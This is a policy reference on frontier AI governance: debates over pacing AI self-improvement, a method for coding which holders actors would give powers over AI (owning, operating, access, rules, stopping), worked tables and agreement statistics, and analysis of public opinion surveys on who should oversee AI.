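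The speed limit would keep a new frontier model out of research on its successors for 60 to 90 days. *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) notes that Anthropic has adopted a wait of 14 days for itself. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares the company to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 km/h to 85 when he ought to stop. Häggström supposes that there might be six more generations of Claude between the start of full self-improvement and the capabilities he fears. Waits of 14 days would then add up to 12 weeks, while waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to between 12 and 18 months, which at least approaches the year or two that Amodei wants. The real delay would be shorter in both cases, because people and older models could continue the research.

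### Who sets the pace?

Sam Altman wrote that he agreed with Amodei "that we need to pace the frontier". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that Altman endorsed pacing without accepting the whole plan. Elon Musk's "Dario is right" committed him to even less. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk later added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Amodei worries about companies using their models internally to build the next ones, and withholding those models from the public would not slow that work.

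Mark Zuckerberg disagreed about who should decide. He supports outside evaluators but would leave the power to stop a model with its developer. In a post of 15 September, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026), he wrote that every lab has the "responsibility and incentive" to move at a safe pace. According to Mint's *Zuckerberg's 'Safety' Jibe at Rivals OpenAI & Anthropic*, he argues that a company that thinks its model is unsafe should simply hold it back. Meta had delayed Muse for several months without asking its rivals to do the same.

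Muse is a fair example of a company acting alone. But a company that values even a two-month lead, as Zuckerberg does, has a strong reason to convince itself that its model is safe. His argument works best for faults that customers would notice and punish, and is weaker for dangers that fall mostly on people who never bought the product.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts Amodei's point that commercial incentives can make companies careless, and for that reason doubts that the industry should police itself. He notes that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow. Brivael Le Pogam, the founder of an AI video company, had the opposite worry. Quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he objected that Amodei's November essay spent pages on controlling AI and none on controlling the officials who could shut it down.

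Governments were less receptive. Trump called fear of AI a "hoax" and said that "whoever wins AI, wins". Alberto Romero writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that China's state-run Global Times called Amodei's plan an attempt to preserve American dominance. The plan needs governments to help with limits between companies and to agree to limits between countries, so these refusals leave most of it to the firms for now.

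### Conditions that recur

Four conditions come up repeatedly in these arguments, though people attach different consequences to them.

| Condition | A dated statement | What it might change |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | July 2026: Altman says companies may have to pace development so that society can "harden" around new capability levels | Whether firms alone should decide when to build and release |
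| Speed | September 2026: Amodei says AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer | Whether the industry and governments should limit the pace |
| Lead over rivals | December 2026: ChinaTalk puts China about six to seven months behind | Whether the United States can regulate before it has a deal with China |
| Who is in office | December 2024: Davidson and Hadshar write that good versions of one project or several depend on the US government doing its job well | Whether to give the state more power |

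Altman's remark, reported in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), followed the Hugging Face attack.

Whether the United States needs an international agreement before it slows AI development depends partly on the size of its lead over China. Many people assume it does, because Chinese companies would otherwise overtake American ones. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that Chinese labs save effort by following close behind the leaders, for example by training on American models' outputs, and that they would be 13 to 14 months behind without that help. If American companies held back their new models for longer, Chinese labs would have less to copy, and the gap might hardly change. Limits on computing power or automated research would shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it. If this is right, national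 governments could act first, and an international institution would be less urgent.

The New Indian Express is more sceptical of slowing down while trying to stay ahead. It describes a model of a two-country race, from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, in which the outcome depends on the capability gap, the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control, and uncertainty about whether the prize exists. Depending on these values, both countries pause, both race, both would like to pause but distrust each other, or the leader pauses while the other sprints to catch up. In the model, the country behind stops sprinting if it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, but not if its chip supply is cut. On that view, sharing evidence of accidents with Beijing might do more to bring about a slowdown than tighter export controls.

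Many voters' trust in government changes with the party in power, but people seldom say that their answer depends on who is in office. A law that gives the president power over AI companies also gives it to the next president, so someone who trusts only the current one has a reason to prefer a court or an independent agency.

### When a condition can be tested

A condition can be tested if its author says what to measure, what result would change the answer, and who would judge. The author should also say which power would then move, and to whom. The June framework does well by this standard. Its duties apply to developers that train a model with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. An accountant and an engineer could check whether a company qualifies. Anthropic proposes reviewing the numbers at least once a year,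 since dangerous models will probably need less computing power over time.

Anthropic's 14-day wait is nearly as clear, provided someone outside the company can see when training ended and whether the new model "advances the frontier". The second may be difficult to judge. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the AI writer Nathan Lambert argues that nobody can measure the frontier, though he still prefers "pacing" to "pause". The November delay in training Anthropic's next model has no test for when it should end. Anthropic moved the start to January and will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress, so the company itself decides when the delay ends.

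OpenAI's Charter says what the company would do, but leaves room to argue about whether a rival is "value-aligned" or "close" to AGI. Amodei's statement that Anthropic "would stop" if it came to believe AI couldn't be built safely is vaguer still, because he doesn't say what evidence would convince him. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, asks him to say whether he would want a pause that included every relevant party. Amodei's objections to a pause are that authoritarian states might get ahead, that AI has great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. A worldwide pause would address only the first, so a yes or no would show how much the other two matter to him.

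Some conditions can leave every company waiting for the others to act. Lawfare quotes one leading developer as expecting to slow down or pause if others near the frontier verifiably did the same. If every company took that position, none would stop, even though all might be willing to. Antitrust law could also discourage them from discussing a joint pause. Embedded evaluators would help by letting each company check the others' promises, but Mowshowitz reports that labs promised evaluators full access and have not given it, partly to protect trade secrets.

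Appeals to the race with China can postpone an answer indefinitely. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Zuckerberg warned the Senate in 2018 that restricting work on technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. Companies have made similar arguments ever since. If oversight has to wait until America's lead is safe, and nobody says how many months would be safe, firms keep their powers by default. A person who said Washington should regulate alone while China is at least three months behind would be giving a definite answer, which a new estimate of China's lag could change.

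A company can drop even a precise condition that it set for itself. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz lists among critics' complaints that Anthropic's revised safety policy dropped its commitment to slow or stop on its own if it couldn't provide enough assurance about the risks. A threshold in a law is harder to remove than one in a company policy, because the company can't change the law alone.

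A position that depends on future conditions can still call for action now. Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, are unsure whether automated AI research will become dangerous enough to justify a slowdown. They want the US government to take steps now that would do little harm if the danger proved exaggerated, so that it could slow development later if necessary. Without that preparation, officials might see that a slowdown was needed but have no way to impose one.

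## How to code an actor's position

In 2023 OpenAI called for an international authority over superintelligence. In June 2026 it called for federal rules that would leave each developer to decide whether to release a model. A reader would classify OpenAI under international institutions from the first statement alone, but could argue for either governments or firms from the second alone. Coding applies fixed rules to such cases so that two people who start from the same documents should reach the same table entries, or at least be able to find the step where they diverged.

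### The procedure

1. Choose one actor, one date and one class of system. "OpenAI, 2 June 2026, the most capable models" is specific enough. "The AI industry" isn't, because its members disagree.
2. Collect what the actor had written or said by that date. Use the actor's own words, and give an official document more weight than an executive's passing remark.
3. Mark which of the five powers each statement concerns: owning, operating, deciding access, making rules or stopping. Many statements concern none of them.
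4. For each power, divide a total of 1 among the holders to whom the actor would give it.
5. Record conditions in a separate column, such as a fallback, a sequence or a threshold.
6. Put a question mark beside every entry that rests on inference, and keep the quotation behind it.

Step 4 needs a convention because actors don't state as a number how much of a power each holder should have. A sole holder gets 1, and two equal partners get 0.5 each. A leading holder gets 0.7 and a junior partner 0.3. Finer divisions need support in the text. A body that can only advise gets 0.

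The power to stop a system needs a separate rule because any firm can switch off its own product. Coders assign this power to whoever could halt the system against its operator's wishes, or to the operator if the proposal gives nobody else that ability. To avoid counting the same veto twice, they code a veto over a model's release as stopping and a limit on which customers may use it as access.

Step 2's requirement to use first-hand sources can change an entry. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (2026) lists several things that OpenAI wanted the law to require in September. One is a "gate" before deployment, a test of whether a model behaves as people intend. But OpenAI's own post, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), mentions such a gate only as something the company had introduced for its model Astra,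 before wider internal use. A coder who relied on the news report might wrongly record that OpenAI had offered the state the power to require a gate.

Rivals are even worse sources for an actor's position. In October, while explaining how OpenAI differed from Anthropic, Sam Altman described people who think AI is so dangerous "that a single lab in San Francisco should have it", according to The Standard's *OpenAI's Altman says AI benefits warrant accepting some risks*. The remark is good evidence that Altman opposes control by one lab, but coders shouldn't use it to fill any cell in Anthropic's row.

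### Silence, vague words and "no one"

Most actors say nothing about at least one power. The coder leaves that cell blank and omits it from any average. Filling it with the present arrangement would be a mistake, because silence may mean approval, indifference or that the question never came up. But if a demand only makes sense with a particular holder, the coder can enter that holder with a question mark. For example, someone who asks companies to protect their unreleased weights presumably expects companies to hold them.

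"Democratic control" is harder to code. It can mean an elected legislature, a vote among countries, a citizens' assembly, or simply wide access, so the coder should look for a mechanism and code that. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) says people around the world should "democratically decide" the limits on AI systems, but admits that the company doesn't yet know how to design a mechanism for this, so the phrase gets no share. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) assigns the rules to democratic governments and describes the work it wants from Congress and a federal agency, so there "democratic" means the state. A principle may also rule something out without choosing a holder. One in OpenAI's *Introducing AI Futures* is that law should, where possible, empower individuals and small organisations "rather than centralizing power", which a supporter of markets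 and a supporter of open weights could both accept.

If a general phrase conflicts with a specific mechanism, the mechanism wins and the phrase goes in the notes.

"No one" counts as a sixth holder, coded N. Its meaning depends on the column. In the operating column, N means the system shouldn't exist. In the stopping column, it means nobody should be able to withdraw the system, which is what some supporters of open weights want. These views are nearly opposite, so adding up the Ns across the five powers would be meaningless.

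Coders do not record forecasts as positions. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner writes that the US government "will be at the helm" and that the leading labs will merge "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are his). These are predictions, so a coder who wants to give the state a share of operation has to find passages where he recommends it.

When an actor would trust a group of states, the coder has to decide whether that group is an international institution. Carnegie Endowment (2024) separates intergovernmental institutions, which only sovereign states can join, from arrangements that also involve corporations and civil society. This distinction works for coding if the non-state members have a vote. A looser coalition may not be an institution. Under the "Chips for Peace" plan in Lawfare, for example, the United States and its allies would each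 commit to regulating frontier AI at home. The entry is "national governments" if each government writes and enforces its own rules, and "international institutions" if a treaty sets the rules or a common body can overrule a member.

The plan in Trager, Harack and Reuel (2023) needs both entries because its rules are international, but only the states that control specialised hardware have the means to stop a violator. The plan would certify whole countries against international standards for AI, and states could then refuse to export the hardware to countries that failed. The entries for owning and operating stay blank.

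Another mistake is to let ownership decide the other entries. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes a board of technical experts with binding authority, and emergency pauses that either leaders or technical staff could trigger. Even if a government owned such a project, its ministers might not be the only people able to stop it.

### OpenAI in 2023 and 2026

The letters in the tables stand for firms (F), national governments (S, for states), international institutions (I), multistakeholder bodies (M), open communities (O) and no one (N). A dash means the actor didn't say.

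| OpenAI | Owning | Operating | Access | Rules | Stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023, superintelligence | – | F 0.5, I 0.5? | F 0.5, I 0.5? | I 0.7, S 0.3 | I 1? |
| May 2023, less capable systems | – | F 0.5, O 0.5? | – | S 1? | – |
| June 2026, most capable models | F 1? | F 1? | F 1 | S 1 | F 1? |

The 2023 statement by Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever needs two rows because it treats two classes of system differently. An authority like the International Atomic Energy Agency would inspect systems above some threshold of capability or computing power, require audits, test compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. It would leave other matters, such as what an AI may say, to individual countries, so states get 0.3 of the rules. Companies and open-source projects could build models below the threshold without licences or audits. The three men wrote that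 society's likely approaches to those systems seemed appropriate, which the table lists, with some doubt, as ordinary national law.

The operating cell for superintelligence is doubtful because the proposal includes two alternatives. Major governments could set up a joint project that existing efforts would join, or developers could stay separate and agree to limit how much capability grows each year. Neither is preferred, so each gets half. The stopping cell is also doubtful. The agency's listed powers don't include an explicit right to end a project, but it would need something close to one to enforce a limit on growth.

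The conditions column for 2023 would record a threshold and a sequence. In the sequence, companies would first adopt parts of the scheme voluntarily, individual countries could then put it into law, and the international agency would come later. The row records the arrangement OpenAI ultimately wanted.

By June 2026 the company had a detailed plan for the United States. Congress would build on the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, and then override state laws that covered the same risks. Large developers would undergo a yearly independent audit. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, would evaluate the most capable models before their public release.

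CAISI's job would be to recommend changes, "not to approve or block deployments". If it missed a statutory deadline because it lacked staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty. The agency would therefore have less power than a licensing office, so the power to stop a model is coded as belonging to firms, even though the document's title refers to democratic governance. The code has a question mark because OpenAI also says that no single lab should decide the pace of AI. It wants democratic processes to decide the pace, but it proposes no way for them to halt a particular model.

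The question mark under "operating" is there for a smaller reason. OpenAI wants America to have enough strategic computing capacity to "evaluate, govern, and deploy" frontier systems when national security requires it, and "deploy" might mean that the government runs some of them itself.

A commentary from the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) argues that the duties listed in the blueprint form a sequence with some unstated prerequisites. The blueprint does state that the compulsory evaluations would begin only after CAISI had enough expertise and capacity. A coder should record that condition, because until Congress meets it, the state would have less influence than the row suggests.

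International institutions come first in the 2023 row for superintelligence and are absent from the 2026 row. The two rows concern different systems, so this absence does not show that OpenAI had given up on them. In 2023 the company meant AI "dramatically more capable than even AGI", whereas the blueprint deals with models that developers were about to release. It may be fairer to compare the 2026 row with the 2023 row for less capable systems, which shows a change towards more oversight, from no licences or audits to compulsory audits and evaluations. OpenAI never quantified its 2023 threshold, so which comparison is right remains uncertain.

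The company's position also kept changing after June. In July, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) presented a national standard as groundwork for a "US-led global framework". On 9 September, Lehane wrote that governments should set shared safety bars for when and how development should slow or stop, and that compatible international standards would be necessary. Six days later, Constantin (2026) reported in *Sam Altman* that Altman would have OpenAI slow down without waiting for Congress. In October he defended a "lighter-touch regulatory stance". On 4 November, according to *OpenAI Executive Proposes AI Policy Agenda Ahead of 2028 U.S. Election* (Jolyen, 2026), Lehane called for mechanisms to restrict or shut down dangerous systems.

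Each of these would need its own dated row. They mostly affect stopping, which may be moving from firms towards the state, though the report of the November essay doesn't specify who would operate the shutdown mechanism.

### One label, several labels or shares

The simplest format gives each actor one label, and the next simplest lists every holder the actor would trust with something. The procedure above uses shares for each power. OpenAI's June blueprint and Dario Amodei's essay of 30 November, which would let the government block a model's training or release, are a good test of the three formats.

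| Format | OpenAI, June 2026 | Amodei, November 2026 | What the format loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| One label | Firms or governments, depending on the coder | Firms or governments, depending on the coder | That different holders have different powers |
| Several labels | Firms, governments | Firms, governments | Which holder has which power |
| Shares for each power | Governments make the rules; firms have the rest | Governments make the rules and can stop a model; firms have the rest | How partners share a decision, and how strict the rules are |

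Giving each actor one label is quick, and it works for those who would give every power over frontier AI to the same holder. For most others, the coder has to decide which power matters most, and usually does so without saying so. Giving an actor several labels avoids that choice, but OpenAI and Amodei then get the same labels even though they disagree about whether a government should be able to stop a model.

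Shares show that disagreement, but they can look more exact than the evidence supports. An entry of 0.5 each for a firm and a government might mean that both must agree, that either can act alone, that each handles different cases, or that the author hasn't decided. A system is much harder to shut down if both must agree than if either can act alone. Coders should therefore write "both", "either", "divided" or "undecided" beside any split.

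A share also doesn't show whether the holder is likely to use the power. The FRONTIER Act, a bill from US representatives Trahan and Obernolte, includes an emergency shutdown authority, so it would give the state a share of 1 for stopping. Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *AI #179 Part 2* that enforcement would depend on one under secretary of commerce, and that if that official weren't interested, nobody else could enforce the law, including individual US states.

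### Measuring concentration

Shares allow some simple arithmetic. Suppose somebody would let firms choose most of their customers, give governments nearly as much say, and let an international body settle a few disputes. The shares for access might be 0.5 for firms, 0.4 for states and 0.1 for international institutions. Squaring and adding them gives a concentration score:

0.5² + 0.4² + 0.1² = 0.25 + 0.16 + 0.01 = 0.42

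A single holder scores 1, and five equal holders score 0.2. Economists use the same sum to measure how much a few companies dominate a market. Dividing 1 by the score gives about 2.4, so this position is roughly as concentrated as one with two or three equal holders.

The score counts kinds of holder, not individual organisations. *Open Global Investment comparisons and critique* uses the name "OGI-N" for versions of Nick Bostrom's shareholder model with N companies. OGI-1 and OGI-10 both give firms a share of 1 in operating and score 1, though a world with ten AGI companies is much less concentrated than a world with one. Measuring concentration between organisations requires a separate count of them.

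Averaging across the five powers is riskier. OpenAI's June row averages 0.8 for firms and 0.2 for states. An actor who would let industry write all the rules but let ministers turn off any model would get the same average, because the state again has one power out of five. The two positions would lead to very different results in an emergency.

Averaging shares across powers also hides the difference between sharing a power and separating powers. If an actor gives each of the five powers wholly to a different holder, every power scores 1, the maximum. Averaging the shares first gives each holder 0.2, so the score falls to 0.2, the minimum. Both scores are correct, because one holder decides alone within each power but no holder dominates the whole arrangement.

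Giving the five entries equal weight is a further assumption. Under the US export-control order of June 2026, for example, power over access mattered more than Anthropic's ownership. A coder who wants a summary can choose weights and publish them, but it is usually better to keep the entries separate.

### Can the holders be ranked?

Two published classifications suggest that no general ranking of the holders exists. A ranking would simplify the arithmetic, because each actor could have a single score if firms were 1, national governments 2 and international institutions 3.

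*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) sorts forms of governance by who enforces them and when. The enforcers are subnational groups (such as companies and professional bodies), national governments, and international bodies. They can act while developers are building a technology, as it spreads to new owners, or when people use it. This produces nine categories. For example, an agency that monitors large training runs falls under "International Verification", a "CERN for AI" under "International Monopoly", and licensing the use of AI under "National Standards".

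The agency OpenAI proposed in 2023 fits International Verification quite well, and its alternative, a joint government project, is closer to International Monopoly. The 2026 blueprint mostly belongs under National Standards. The grid therefore shows that OpenAI's main checkpoint moved from building a system to releasing it, which the shares miss. But the grid has a place only for the enforcer, not for a separate owner. It also puts ICANN, the domain-name body, in the subnational column with professional associations, and has no column for open communities.

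Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that no single approach dominates the others, because the best enforcer depends on the problem. If developers would all willingly follow a common standard once they knew it, a professional body can publish one. In 1975, for example, biologists meeting at Asilomar in California agreed on precautions for research that combined DNA from different organisms, and their agreement shaped later practice. But a professional body can only shame or exclude people, and stronger penalties are needed when a developer could gain a fortune, or a state a military advantage, by breaking the rules. Emery-Xu and colleagues think advanced AI will often be like that, so they expect states or international bodies to be necessary, but they think it is too early to choose among the international options.

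Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, do rank holders. They argue for a "Right to AI", by which they mean a right of communities to help govern the systems that affect them. They adapt a ladder that Sherry Arnstein published in 1969, whose eight rungs run from manipulating citizens to letting them decide. Their version has four:

1. Consumers use AI and have little influence beyond surveys and feedback forms.
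2. Private organisations take some public input but keep the decisions.
3. Governments set enforceable standards and consult the public.
4. Citizens govern, for instance through assemblies and jointly owned collections of data.

The ladder measures how much say the public has, along with openness and inclusion. It makes sense to put citizens at the top on that measure, but it is less clear that governments always belong above firms. A dictatorship that ran its own AI laboratory would be on the third rung, above a company that let its users vote on a model's rules. The ladder also has no rung for international institutions, which might include more countries than a national government but be further from any individual voter.

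One of the nine projects that Mushkani and colleagues examine illustrates the top of the ladder. Donors, volunteers, staff and recipient organisations together designed an algorithm for distributing donations. Tested on past data, it favoured poorer areas more than the earlier human decisions had. The participants knew the problem at first hand and could judge the results, which would be much harder with a model that might help somebody make a pathogen. Mushkani and colleagues accept that in fields such as aviation, communities might set the aims while specialists handled the technical limits.

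The order of the holders depends on the question. Open communities rank first on how many people can run a model and last on whether anyone can withdraw one. Treating the holders as numbers therefore gives meaningless results. If firms are coded 1, national governments 2 and international institutions 3, an actor who splits a power equally between firms and international institutions averages 2, the code for national governments, which the actor never mentioned.

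### Checking one coder against another

A second person should code the same statements without seeing the first person's entries. Ten actors and five powers make 50 items. Suppose the coders name the same leading holder for 35 of them, or 70%. If both coders used four labels equally often, they would agree on 25% of the items (4 × 0.25²) by chance alone.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible beyond chance:

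(0.70 − 0.25) ÷ (1 − 0.25) = 0.45 ÷ 0.75 = 0.60

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. By a common rule of thumb, 0.60 is moderate agreement, which is enough to show that the rules work but not to settle individual cells. This version of kappa treats every disagreement as equally serious, which suits holders that have no natural order.

Kappa depends heavily on the chance figure. If there were only two labels and both coders chose "firms" for 80% of the items, they would agree by chance on 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%, of them. The same 70% agreement would then give a kappa of only 0.06. This could easily happen with ownership, where most actors leave firms in place.

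Kappa can also exaggerate a small difference. If one coder gives firms 0.5 and states 0.4, and the other reverses them, they disagree about only a tenth of the power. But their leading holders differ, so kappa counts this as a complete disagreement. For shares, coders can add up the absolute differences and halve the total, which gives 0.1 here. When they disagree by much more than 0.1, they should go back to the quotations before they compromise on a number.

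### Ten actors, power by power

The table is this reference's own coding of positions from the earlier sections. No second coder has checked it, so it has no kappa score for intercoder agreement. The actors represent a range of views, and the number of entries for a holder doesn't measure how popular that holder is.

| Actor and date | Owning | Operating | Access | Rules | Stopping | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
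| Ackerman, 2026 | S 1 | S 1? | S 1? | S 1? | S 1 | None stated |
| Senator Sanders, 2026, existing companies | F 0.5, S 0.5 | F 0.7, S 0.3? | – | S 1 | S 1? | No one for superintelligence |
| Thierer, June 2026 | F 1 | F 1 | F 1 | S 1 | F 1? | None stated |
| Zuckerberg, August–September 2026 | F 1? | F 0.7, O 0.3 | F 0.7, O 0.3 | F 1? | F 1 | Would adjust if harms appear |
| Amodei, November 2026 | F 1? | F 1 | F 1? | S 1 | S 1 | Sequence of steps |
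| Ball, 2025 | F 1? | F 1 | F 1 | M 0.7, S 0.3? | F 1 | Developers may opt out |
| Bostrom, 2025 | F 1? | F 1? | F 0.7, S 0.3 | S 1 | S 0.7, I 0.3? | Chosen partly for feasibility |
| MacAskill, 2026 | I 1 | I 0.7, F 0.3? | I 1 | I 1 | I 0.5, S 0.5? | None stated |
| Miotti, 2026, superintelligence | N 1 | N 1 | N 1 | I 1 | S 1? | None stated |
| Goertzel, June 2026 | O 1? | O 1 | O 1 | O 1? | O 1? | AGI must run without giant data centres |

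Zuckerberg, Amodei and Ball have question marks under owning because those entries are inferences. All three write about how companies should behave, and their proposals make little sense unless companies keep ownership of the systems. Amodei's access entry is a similar inference.

Ackerman is clear that the state should take over the companies but says much less about how it would run them. The table is based on the assumption that the state, as the new owner, would take the other powers too.

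The government's voting shares in Sanders's plan suggest a power to stop, but shareholders don't normally run a company day to day. The government's board members could in theory also decide who gets access, but his proposal doesn't discuss this, so the access cell stays blank.

Thierer proposes no special authority that could halt a model. A court could still order a harmful product off the market under ordinary law, so a coder who gave courts more weight would move part of Thierer's entry to the state. Zuckerberg's rules entry is also uncertain. He would leave the criteria for each release to Meta's independent directors, but he may be assuming that existing law would also apply.

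Ball's private regulators get M because M is the nearest category, and the state gets a junior share because it licenses them. A coder who created a separate category for private certifiers would move Ball's entry there.

The doubts about Bostrom's row are the most complicated. His abstract allows for a government framework "and/or a public-private partnership", and a partnership could give the state part of the operation. Foreign governments that bought shares would be part-owners. The power to stop belongs mainly to the host government, and the countries holding the cryptographic keys have a smaller share of it. Bostrom adds that he is proposing the model so that people can compare it with other options, not out of a very high level of conviction. The row is therefore better evidence of what his model contains than of whom he would trust.

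If the leader of any founding country could use MacAskill's kill switches alone, the power to stop belongs to individual governments, even though a treaty grants it. If the founders had to vote, it would belong to the institution. The table's entry falls between the two. His entry for operating the project doesn't show that the United States would hold a majority of votes. In Forethought, he writes that most of the benefit comes from giving the project a monopoly on developing AGI and making it harder for the leading country to become a dictatorship. He might accept quite different vote shares if they achieved both.

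The coding for stopping in Miotti's row is doubtful. Each government would enforce the ban at home, but the others would pressure any government that didn't, so some coders would assign part of the power to stop to international institutions.

Goertzel's network could count as a multistakeholder body instead of an open community, because its members would vote. The entry under stopping assumes that they could also vote to shut down part of the network. This may overstate their power if Goertzel is right that nobody could enforce a pause.

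Thierer's row has the same shares as OpenAI's for June 2026. In both, firms own and operate frontier AI, decide access and have the last word on stopping, while the state makes the rules. But they disagree about how much the state should do with that power. Thierer wants rules that apply to business in general, while OpenAI wants compulsory audits and federal evaluations written for frontier developers.

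## What surveys find when they ask the public

Unlike coders, who work from whatever an actor has written, pollsters have to choose the answer categories in advance. Respondents must fit their views into those categories, so the choice of categories can strongly affect the results. Most polls about AI leave out at least one of the five kinds of holder.

The poll that comes closest to asking who should hold frontier AI is from RAND, an American research institute. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports a survey of 2,000 US adults conducted in March and April 2025, with responses weighted to match the population.

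### One choice out of seven

The survey asked people who they would "trust most to manage and operate" AI systems as the systems become more capable. They could pick one answer: a foreign government, a multinational partnership, a public-private partnership, private firms, the US government, "no oversight necessary" or "none of the above".

The most common answer was "None of the above." More than half of the people who named a holder chose multinational or public-private partnerships, the two most popular options. Private firms and the US government had moderate support.

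Sargent and colleagues call this striking because the same people wanted the United States to lead the world in AI. Asked how important that was, 72% gave it at least 6 out of 10 and 37% gave it 10. They were about equally worried about China leading. Support for monitoring the most capable systems was higher still, with 78% giving it at least 6 and 48% giving it 10. RAND had already published the results on competition under the title *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds*, so headlines about both rivalry and partnership came from the same survey.

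### Who chose what

To find out which views went with which choice, Sargent and colleagues used a multinomial logit model, a common method for choices that have no natural order. The model takes one answer as a baseline, in this case "none of the above". For every other answer, it estimates how the odds of choosing it over the baseline change when somebody's rating on another question is one point higher and the other factors stay the same. For the multinational partnership, the equation is:

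ln(chance of choosing the partnership ÷ chance of choosing "none") = constant + 0.208 × importance of monitoring + other terms

Each extra point in people's rating of monitoring multiplies the odds that they choose the partnership over "none" by e^0.208, or about 1.23. If 20 people choose the partnership for every 30 who choose "none", then among otherwise similar people who rate monitoring one point higher, about 24.6 would choose it for every 30 who choose "none". A five-point difference multiplies the odds by about 2.8.

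The table converts the paper's coefficients in the same way. A number above 1 means people with a higher rating were more likely to choose that answer over "none of the above".

| Answer | One more point for monitoring | One more point of concern about China | One more point for US leadership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multinational partnership | 1.23 | No clear effect | 1.18 |
| Public-private partnership | No clear effect | No clear effect | 1.28 |
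| US government | 1.12 | 1.14 | 1.26 |
| Private firms | 0.91 | 1.11 | 1.19 |
| Foreign government | 0.69 | No clear effect | 1.27 |
| No oversight necessary | 0.73 | No clear effect | 1.31 |

People who cared more about monitoring were more likely to choose a multinational partnership or the US government, and less likely to choose private firms. People who worried more about China favoured the US government and private firms. These are associations, so they don't show that making someone more worried about China would change their answer.

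In the last column, people who thought American leadership important were more likely to choose every answer over "none", including a foreign government. Wanting America to lead is an unlikely reason to want a foreign government to run AI. A likelier explanation is that people with strong feelings about AI tend to name somebody, while people who care less tick "none of the above".

### What "none of the above" might mean

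Sargent and colleagues interpret "none of the above" as having no opinion or preferring not to answer. The last column partly supports this, but the survey had no "don't know" option, so its results can't distinguish people without a view from people who rejected every choice.

Some of the people who chose "none" probably did reject every option. The more important people thought monitoring was, the less likely they were to choose private firms over "none", which is hard to explain if "none" only means indifference. Anyone who thought nobody should operate such systems, or who wanted university scientists or an independent board to run them, would have had to choose "none".

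Supporters of open communities also had no option that fit their view. The paper discusses open-source AI under "minimal or no oversight", but a person can want everyone to have the model weights and still want the police to pursue people who misuse them. That person might not agree that no oversight is necessary.

"Multinational partnership" is ambiguous too. It could mean a treaty organisation, a few American allies or a group of firms, since people often call large companies "multinationals".

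The biggest problem is that the question is about who should operate AI, while the paper draws conclusions about who should oversee it. Someone who wants companies to run the models under a strict federal regulator would reasonably choose "private firms", and the paper would count that as a preference for industry oversight. Sargent and colleagues defend the wording by arguing that the public finds it easier to think about who should manage AI than about how governance should be structured. That may be true, but the answers then belong only in the operating column of a coding table, and the columns for rules and stopping should stay blank.

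In an older survey, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, then at Oxford, asked Americans separately whom they trusted to develop AI and whom they trusted to manage it. Campus Technology's *Who Do We Trust to Develop and Manage AI?* (2019) reports that they interviewed 2,387 people and matched them to a sample of 2,000. University researchers were the most trusted to develop AI, with 50% of respondents expressing at least a fair amount of confidence in them, compared with 49% for the US military. Zhang and Dafoe also asked about particular organisations. Facebook scored lower than the federal government and other technology companies scored higher, so a single average for companies would have hidden a large difference.

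### How the list of answers picks the winner

In December 2025, a Fox News poll asked 1,001 registered voters who should oversee AI. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that 28% chose the tech industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. About one in ten wanted no regulation. The poll did not include an international body as an option.

The top three answers were practically level, given the margin of error of three percentage points. Industry ranked first, but the list split government into three options while keeping industry as one. Together, the government options total 61%.

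The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgians want government to regulate AI; most oppose data centers* (2026) reports that nearly seven in ten likely voters in a Georgia poll wanted the US government to do more to regulate AI instead of leaving companies to regulate themselves. One voter the newspaper interviewed, Julie Durham, wanted both. "I think it's got to be dual," she said. The poll offered only two choices, so it could not record a mixed view like hers.

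Whether people prefer federal or state control also depends on the question. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked in early 2026 whether the federal government or the states should take the lead, 52% chose the federal government. In the Fox poll, slightly more voters chose the states than Congress, but Congress and the president together drew 35%.

Pollsters can also let people give more than one answer. Gallup asked in 2025 who should test AI systems before release. Independent experts got 72%, the government 48% and each company 37%. These add up to 157%, so many people wanted at least two kinds of tester. The University of Melbourne and KPMG also let people endorse several regulators in their study of 47 countries. This format suits people like Durham, but it can't show whom they would back if two regulators disagreed.

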